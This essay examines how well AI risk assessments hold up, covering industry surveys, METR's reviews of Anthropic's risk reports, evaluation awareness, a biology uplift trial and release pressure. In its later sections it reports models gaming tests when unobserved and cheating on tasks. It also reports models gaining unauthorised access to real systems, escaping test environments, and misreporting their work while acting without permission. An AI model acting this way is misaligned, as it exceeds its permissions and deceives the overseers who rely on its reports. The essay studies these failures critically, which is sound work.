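The evidence for ordinary companies is weaker still. In early 2024, Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture surveyed 1,000 organisations with revenues of at least $500 million. About nine in ten said they had fully adopted at least one of six measures for managing data, but fewer than one in a hundred had adopted all six. The organisations reported on themselves, Accenture sells advice on the subject, and the survey excluded small companies. Respondents would be more likely to exaggerate their efforts than to hide them, so the low figure for full adoption is probably more reliable than the high figure for partial adoption.

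Researchers can use annual reports to study companies that did not answer their questions. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission from over 7,000 companies. The share of filings that mentioned risks from AI rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were mentioned most often, and many statements were generic or gave little detail about how the company was responding.

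The rise shows that lawyers and executives have noticed AI, but it is weak evidence of whether companies assess their AI systems. Companies write these passages to warn investors about threats to the business, and a company can copy a warning from a competitor's filing without examining any of its own tools. A company that has carefully tested all its systems may also decide that none of them matters enough to its share price to mention.

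### Time and authority

Surveys and counts can show that an assessment is missing, but interviews are better at explaining why. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI systems in companies. Most of the studies relied on interviews. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they are partly describing their own industry, though their findings are unflattering to it.

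In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had were often acting on their own initiative or responding to bad publicity. Since 2023, more companies have had established testing procedures, staff responsible for using them and written records of the results. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

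More than 120 of the 161 studies nevertheless report that companies give this work less priority than building and launching products. That is about three-quarters of the studies, but the share of companies may be different, because each study counts once whether it covers twelve people or a thousand, and researchers tend to interview people who care about the subject. Still, the finding recurs in different countries and years. Assessors usually have to work to the product team's timetable, and some told researchers that they only had time for a surface check for bias. Companies assign engineers to the product first, which leaves few people with the skills to test it. Start-ups have the most trouble, since they may run out of money before anyone outside asks to see an assessment.

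Assessors often lack authority as well as time. Managers frequently push back when assessors' work would cost money or delay a launch. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner says that when a team learns of a problem late in development, everybody decides to launch and "deal with it later". The company then has known faults that nobody will pay to fix. After seeing this a few times, people may reasonably conclude that a thorough assessment is not worth the effort. Several studies in the review describe practitioners who chose other work for this reason, or who feared that their assessments were turning into box-ticking.

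### Missing skills and missing supplier information

An assessor who misunderstands a test can get it wrong however much time they have. Over 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found gaps in knowledge or training, even among staff responsible for the work. In one, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the data on people's sex. This would not have helped at the retail chain, where the ranking tool had no data on anyone's sex but gave women lower scores because of gaps in employment. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness measure their software offered without knowing which ones were suitable, then tried to use the results to show that the model was fair. On an assessment form, both exercises would appear as completed bias tests.

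More than 100 of the studies describe guidance as too abstract for daily work. A policy may require an engineer to make a system fair without defining fairness for a medical triage model or a chatbot. Most testing tools examine a model's outputs, but the harmful choice may come much earlier, for instance when somebody defines a good applicant as one who resembles past hires.

Systems that organisations buy can be harder to assess. In the Dutch survey, 83 of the 287 systems came from outside suppliers, and one organisation told the Algemene Rekenkamer that it might acquire AI without noticing, because ordinary software increasingly contains some. It would then neither list the system in its inventory nor assess it. Even when the buyer knows about the AI, the vendor may be unable to answer questions about it. According to Deng and colleagues, generative AI has made this worse, because its developers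 build their products from more parts made by others.

### Results that do not say what to fix

Even a well-run test can leave a team not knowing what to do next. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about how they evaluate products built on language models, such as a tool that writes up medical consultations and a chatbot for city services. Most of the practitioners worked with another company's model and could change only the instructions, settings and software around it. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and conferences, so these practitioners may well be keener on evaluation than average. The interviews cover quality as well as risk, but the problems are much the same for both.

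Seventeen of the 19 participants had difficulty turning results into improvements. One team asked a range of people to try its chatbot, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The team accepted the criticism but could not tell whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation. Numerical scores can be just as hard to act on. Another participant's team scored how well a chatbot's answers were supported by the documents it had retrieved. The participant asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5, and the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. When she asked whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product, nobody replied.

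Part of the trouble is technical, because a poor answer may come from the model, the instructions, the search that finds relevant documents or the way these parts interact. One participant described a fault that came from a combination of six things. If each of six parts has just two settings, there are 64 combinations. The team has to run each one repeatedly because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and few teams will do that three weeks before a launch.

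This helps explain why so much testing is still informal. Twelve of the 19 participants began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the product to see whether it feels right. Van der Maden and colleagues defend these checks as sensible for systems whose output has no single correct answer, and they are probably right that no formula can replace a person's judgement of whether a chatbot is patronising. But an impression is hard for anyone else to review. Only six participants described documenting their methods for later use, and one reported that some teams launch without any evaluation.

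The most promising remedy in the interviews was to decide what a failure would mean before running the test. One participant starts by listing the things that must not happen, turns each into a requirement for the product, and attaches every test to a requirement, so that if a test fails, the team knows which requirement the product has broken. For its ranking tool, the retail chain could require that a career break should not lower an applicant's position, then submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year gap. If the CV with the gap repeatedly ranked lower, the chain would know what to ask the vendor to change. It could not have worked that out from an impact ratio of 0.75.

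## Does the evidence support the risk ratings?

Frontier developers have far more money and skill for testing than a team checking a chatbot three weeks before launch, so their ratings ought to rest on better evidence. A rating can still be wrong, or it can be right without enough evidence to show it. If the retail chain had called its ranking tool low-risk without a trial and the tool had turned out to be fair, the chain would have been right by luck, with no reason to expect the tool to stay fair after the vendor's next update.

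Most of the detailed evidence on this question concerns Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and has let METR review several of them.

### A year of METR reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the most favourable. Anthropic had argued that its Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage because they were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR graded the information and the reasoning behind each claim. It agreed that the risk was very low and that each of nine possible routes to sabotage added little to it. The final review lists three significant problems and nine minor ones. An earlier version listed six and 17, many of which Anthropic dealt with before publication.

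METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. A model working on a hard problem usually has to write out its steps, which a monitor can read. But a simple harmful choice may not need any written steps, so METR thought that written reasoning that showed no sign of misconduct was weaker evidence of good behaviour than Anthropic supposed. METR still considered hidden misconduct unlikely, partly because the models were not very capable, though this reason gets weaker as new models improve.

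In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the released report and Anthropic's planned revision, so readers could see the difference. It did the same in May for Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

This time METR found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said that the model could not do the work, up to about 17 percent of all staff might have disagreed (at 95 percent confidence).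 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This would not change the result much, but someone who skips the question may be unsure, and a survey about risk should record that.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 was incapable of research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any of them. As far as anyone can tell, the rating was right, but Anthropic had not shown this when it published the rating. According to the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's planned revisions did not fix this.

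In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues reached a similar verdict on the August argument about misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating of "low" was correct, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight.

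They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which is a more serious criticism than a list of errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose a method gives a rating of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 80 percent of the time when it is high. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance of high risk should lower that only to about 17 percent after seeing a "low" rating, even if the assessment behind it is long and honest.

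The November review came closest to finding a wrong rating. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But Anthropic had said those models had not crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research, a doubling of the usual pace of AI progress, and METR thought they plausibly had. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's figures (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

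A range of 1.3 to 3 cannot settle whether the pace has doubled, but it makes a confident "no" hard to defend. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further than the review and concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The public evidence would have misled outsiders. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

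METR anticipated part of this problem in May, when it complained that Anthropic's argument dealt with full automation of research and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Anthropic turned to a staff survey because its models were passing its tests. METR has the same problem. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes a person about 45 minutes. When METR tested Mythos Preview, only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. If a model completes three tasks out of five, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. METR therefore gives no precise figures for time horizons this long.

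In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Its results also fitted the trend of earlier models, and some information from Anthropic supported METR's judgement.

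By September, METR's assessment depended much more on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with an employee who tracks AI research abilities. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. Using Anthropic's data was sensible because METR had no better source for much of it, but if Anthropic had misjudged its model, METR could easily have repeated the mistake.

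Staff opinion has similar strengths and weaknesses. Employees who work with a model every day notice faults that no benchmark covers, so developers should ask them. But employees also have a stake in the answer, and people are generally bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, offer finer answer options and report other evidence that could give an earlier warning. Outside experts can misjudge the pace too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

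Testers can also underestimate a model if they have not drawn out its full ability. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable because it made clear errors on tasks that would take a person more than tens of minutes. METR replied that the model might do hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive set-up, such as taking the most common answer from 1,000 attempts. If a model is right 40 percent of the time and its errors are spread over many different wrong answers, it will fail most single attempts, but the most common answer out of 1,000 will almost certainly be correct. METR treated this as a minor issue because the set-up was costly and hour-long tasks were still far from dangerous. It would matter more for a stronger model inside a company that can afford the computing power.

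### Models that recognise a test

Testers want to know how a model behaves when it thinks its actions have real effects, but they may not learn this if it can tell that it is being tested.

To check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, Anthropic has an investigator examine the model's internal activity during audits, and a judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness appeared to affect a choice the model made. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. Cheema credits Anthropic with measuring this, but objects that it offers little or no estimate of how far the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without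 that estimate, a reader can't tell how much to discount a good audit result.

A small experiment suggests that the discount could be large. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The work took a couple of days, and Peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with known flaws, so it does not always behave well when tested.

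Suppose a model misbehaves at those rates, 34 percent when it does not suspect a test and 7 percent when it does. If it recognises nine out of ten audit scenarios as tests, it will misbehave in about 10 percent of them, less than a third of the rate in real use. More capable models may recognise more of the scenarios, which would improve audit results even if the models behaved no better in real use.

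OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses models' awareness of being tested as a limit on fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI supplements such tests by monitoring its models during training and internal use, simulating deployment, and having auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real work is probably the best of these remedies because the model is not being tested, but by then the model already has access to real systems.

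### A written test and a laboratory

A model can look less dangerous than it is if the tests are too easy for it, if testers fail to draw out its full abilities, or if it detects that it is being tested. Benchmarks can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Leading models do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. This suggests that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but the tests use well-formed questions and score only the model's answers. They don't measure whether an amateur would know what to ask, notice wrong answers and be able to do the laboratory work by hand.

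In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks working alone on five laboratory tasks that together represent the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

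Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). On the task of growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a gap that could be due to chance. But the AI users got further on average, with a higher share of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task. AI users became less convinced during the study that the models were helping them, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

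A developer that concluded from benchmark scores alone that novices could now do this work would have overrated the risk from mid-2025 models. But the trial does not show that the risk was negligible. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6, so the models may have slightly reduced people's success or more than doubled it. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent.

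The result is also old. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had already released stronger models by the time the paper appeared the following February. Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in trials of biological help and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, but his statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), gives no figures. A developer that has to rate a model before release can't wait eight months for a trial of it, but it can run trials regularly to learn how far its quicker tests overstate or understate the help people actually get.

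### The classifiers that were off for eleven months

A rating also depends on whether the safeguards cited to support it are working. The classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons were off for Anthropic's outside raters from May 2025 until April 2026. According to the security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, about 50,000 raters had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models during that time. Only the firms that supplied the raters had vetted them. The setting that turned off the blocking also stopped flagged exchanges from being recorded, so nobody could notice the fault by reading the logs.

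Anthropic later had another of its models, Sonnet 5, search the transcripts the company had kept. The search flagged 62 transcripts, not counting authorised attack exercises, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. Anthropic also argues that meaningful help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, which would leave many transcripts to find. The argument is reasonable, but the search covered only the transcripts Anthropic had kept, and Sonnet 5 may have missed misuse in those.

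The fault probably did no harm, so Anthropic's earlier rating for known biological weapons may have been right about the outcome. But Anthropic had counted on a safeguard that was missing for 50,000 people, and it revised the rating after discovering the gap. The fault was in a setting, so better capability tests would not have found it. A weekly check that sent a forbidden request through every route to the models, and raised an alarm if any model answered, would have found it within days.

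The same commentary describes how agents working for an employee, outside Anthropic's automated monitoring, deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks one agent made a mistake while trying to remove its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic's argument about misalignment relies on monitoring, which at that time did not cover all the work on some of its most sensitive machines.

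### Tests that reached real systems

All four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems came from cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July 2026. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent and missed the set that contained the fourth case. In the later search, of about 481 million transcripts, a simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that showed any. The other 98 percent got only the scan, so the reassuring result depends on real access always leaving such signs.

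The fourth case happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The following month, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" without knowing about the incident. The people who wrote the rating would have wanted this evidence, although one incident in a faulty test does not prove the rating wrong.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. According to Mowshowitz, it first wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained them better than "misaligned goals" did, and later retreated from that position. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This explanation also covers the separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the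 testers had deliberately left internet access on. The later account is more convincing, because the misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems but not everything they did there. Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

### What other developers let outsiders check

Almost all of these faults are public because Anthropic disclosed them or allowed METR to review its work. Anthropic reported the eleven-month gap in its own risk report. It found the transcripts of the fourth incident while gathering material to share with METR, so preparing for an outside review exposed an error before the review began. If developers were ranked by their number of known faults, one that published a one-page assurance and allowed no outside review would rank above Anthropic. The models' faults also extend beyond one company. In the AI Security Institute's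 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unauthorised actions against real targets and Mythos 5 took the other 17, according to the security blog.

Anthropic's openness does not strengthen the evidence for its risk ratings, though the company deserves credit for it and outsiders have a reason to believe it will disclose the next fault too. METR read more of Anthropic's evidence than the public could and still found the support for two ratings inadequate. Anthropic can also disclose only the faults it notices, and it took almost a year to notice the problem with the classifiers.

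Other developers have allowed some checking. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist about things that could have made the results misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident in its measurements. METR also had AI review the model's written reasoning. This turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Anthropic answered a similar checklist that year for the review of its sabotage report, but METR could not publish those answers.

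METR stated that the companies in its early 2026 pilot (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In this respect, the pilot compares well with the heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic. But it covered only one kind of risk and one month, from mid-February to mid-March.

OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to regularly publish an argument about overall risk as detailed as Anthropic's. Without one, a reviewer can test a company's models and inspect its safeguards, but cannot check its reasoning claim by claim for errors such as a missing survey answer counted as a "no".

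## What happens to assessments when a release is at stake?

A risk report has little value if nobody would delay or change a release because of it. When an assessor asks for more time close to the launch date, the company loses revenue for every week it waits and may lose customers to a competitor that releases sooner. The company may also prefer a shallow assessment from the start, because a deeper one could give it a reason to delay.

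### Why a company may release too early

Suppose a developer could spend four more weeks on safeguards for a new model. Waiting would cost it $20 million and cut the chance of an accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The accident would do $2 billion of harm, and the developer would pay a quarter of that through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The figures are illustrative.

| | Release now | Release after four weeks |
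|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 3% of $2 billion = $60 million | 1% of $2 billion = $20 million |
| Developer's quarter of the harm | $15 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the delay | None | $20 million |
| Total cost to the developer | $15 million | $25 million |
| Total cost to society | $60 million | $40 million |

Waiting saves society $40 million in expected harm and costs the developer $20 million. But the developer itself saves only $10 million by waiting, so it releases the model now. It would have to bear half the harm to break even by waiting.

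The same calculation affects how closely the developer examines the risk. With these figures, it would delay the release only if the chance of an accident without the delay were at least 5 percent. If its engineers already believe the chance is between 2 and 4 percent, a more precise estimate within that range would not change the decision, so a manager who cares only about profit would not pay for a careful study.

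Now suppose the developer in this example has a competitor. Of the $20 million that a four-week delay would cost, $5 million is revenue lost by starting late, and $15 million is revenue lost because customers sign with the competitor in the meantime. Without the competitor, the delay would cost $5 million and save the developer $10 million, so it would wait. Cost and competition are easy to confuse because both appear in the accounts as money lost through delay, but only the loss to the competitor would disappear if every developer waited.

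### The race model

A race can reduce safety even when the winner bears the full harm of a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

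A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams have all chosen the same level of safety, *s*, and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, so it loses ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

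In this model, μ measures how much skill matters relative to skimping on safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it rises to 80 percent. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. A higher μ also lowers the risk.

In the model, if the two hostile teams learn how capable they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak or that its rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. AI developers publish benchmark scores with every release and follow one another's closely. The model does not cover publishing results about safeguards.

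A common argument against acting alone is that a cautious company would merely let a reckless one win. In the model, acting alone does some good but greatly reduces the cautious team's chance of winning. If one of the two hostile teams switches to complete safety while the other stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 44 percent, and the cautious team's chance of winning falls from 50 to 12.5 percent. If both switched, each would still win half the time and there would be no risk of disaster.

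Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed a single race with a single prize. Real developers release several AI models a year, share the market, and can lose customers after an accident. Even in their model, more competitors do not always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that has no need to cut corners. The model explains how competition could make assessments shallower, but whether it has done so must be checked against what developers have done.

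### Testing time in 2024 and 2025

The best-known accounts of rushed testing come from anonymous sources. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

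In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now had days to test a model, down from months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

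That reply is partly reasonable. A computer can run a thousand fixed questions overnight, and running them more slowly would not make anyone safer. Elicitation is harder to speed up, because people have to notice that a model is failing for some avoidable reason, change the set-up and try again. The two newspaper reports agree, but outsiders cannot check either of them, and people who talk to reporters about rushed testing are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy with it. METR, however, stated publicly that spring, under its own name, that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with simple set-ups.

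Late publication is easier to verify, since anyone can compare the dates of a model's release and its documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI's card for Grok 4 followed the model by about six weeks. A company that publishes a card late may still have finished its tests before release, but customers and outside experts had no chance to question the results before people began using the models.

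### Ten business days

The evidence for 2026 comes from METR's published summaries, which give dates and terms, rather than from anonymous accounts. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and called the result a preliminary assessment. It worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

Claude Opus 5.5 came three weeks later. METR (2026) again had ten business days and ran five tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to verify that Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold in its policy.

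METR published its summaries on Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps between them were twelve, three and seven weeks. The two September summaries were only about 15 working days apart, so a second ten-day test would not have fitted between them. METR was also carrying out its much larger study of research at Anthropic that month.

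Other developers were releasing models at a similar pace. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 in one July issue of the AI Safety Newsletter. OpenAI had first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked for time to assess its capabilities. The government had intervened similarly over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

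Assessments can still be thorough when releases come quickly. If each model is only slightly better than the last, as OpenAI assumes in its case for iterative deployment, assessors can reuse most of their tests and concentrate on what has changed. METR does something like this when it relies on trends from earlier models. But an error in one assessment can then carry over into the next, and nobody has much time to go back and look for it.

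The dates for Mythos 5.2 also weaken the explanation that haste before a release limits assessments. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot through Anthropic's API and received some further information from the company. It recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the summary came out with the model's system card, so an imminent launch was not what limited the test.

More time would not always have helped either. Mythos 5 did so well on METR's tasks that METR wrote it would need to develop more hard ones to find the model's limits by testing alone. Another two weeks with the existing tasks would have made the scores more precise, but the tasks were too easy to show those limits.

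### Commitments that depend on rivals

A company under pressure to release can shorten its tests or change what the results require it to do. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a blogger's critique, points out that the developers set their own thresholds, run their own evaluations, judge their own compliance and can revise the rules whenever they like.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises that it will first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

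These conditions are worth having, particularly the public acknowledgement, but the clause still makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the least careful company in the industry. If five developers had such a clause, one careless release could entitle the other four to relax their safeguards. They would not have to, but each would lose its simplest argument for keeping them, that it had promised to do so.

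Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it stopped promising to pause if its safeguards were not ready. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributed the change to pressure from competitors and the need for enough flexibility to remain viable, in comments to Time magazine. This summary is second-hand, but it agrees with the wording of the policy.

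The change can be defended. A promise that a company would break under pressure falsely reassures outsiders, and a more modest promise that it keeps may be worth more. A careful developer that stopped while others carried on would also lose influence over how the industry develops. But the old promise was supposed to bind Anthropic when it became hard to keep. Anthropic removed it before then, so nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

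The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest study of such changes. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some had cited conditions about competitors. The reviewers wrote that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They urged Anthropic to reverse its February change and OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

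Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Reviewers with other views might have given higher grades. The finding about pledges depends much less on opinion, because anyone can compare the old and new wording of the public policies.

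The Future of Life Institute reports that, at about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, within days of each other, and the head of Google DeepMind also said he would support a pause. All of them made this conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that each could verify. Nobody had defined what would start or end a pause. The teams in the race model would behave the same way, because each would accept complete safety if the others did, but none wants to go first.

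### OpenAI's two halts

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its index does not cover the most important counterexamples. In August and September, OpenAI twice changed its plans because of what its testers found.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity, and paused some work on it |
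| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating |
| By 4 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| Week of 21 September | Paused the training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | Announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 23 October | Described stronger containment and the resumption of frontier training |

By its own account, OpenAI reached its conclusion one evening in August, after a few days of tests, and announced it the next day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of its own model's abilities. Every earlier OpenAI model had been rated High or below. Constantin also noted the awkward timing, since models that OpenAI was testing with safeguards deliberately lowered had escaped from their test environments at least three times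 in the preceding three weeks.

The finding clearly had consequences for OpenAI, but how serious they were is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the release could be delayed, but also that nobody outside the company knew the planned date. If OpenAI had always intended to release Astra in September, the halt may have set it back very little.

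The release came less than four weeks after the first announcement and within three days of the confirmed rating. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, treated this as a company issuing a warning and going ahead regardless, which is a little unfair because OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards are adequate. But OpenAI itself decided that four weeks of work had made the safeguards strong enough, and it stood to gain from that conclusion whether or not it was right.

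GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a scheduled release. The Wall Street Journal's Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October and did better than its predecessors at difficult tasks. But OpenAI's researchers found that it had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services that might be unsafe. The Associated Press's Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, whereas Zeff reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release and would concentrate on safer future models.

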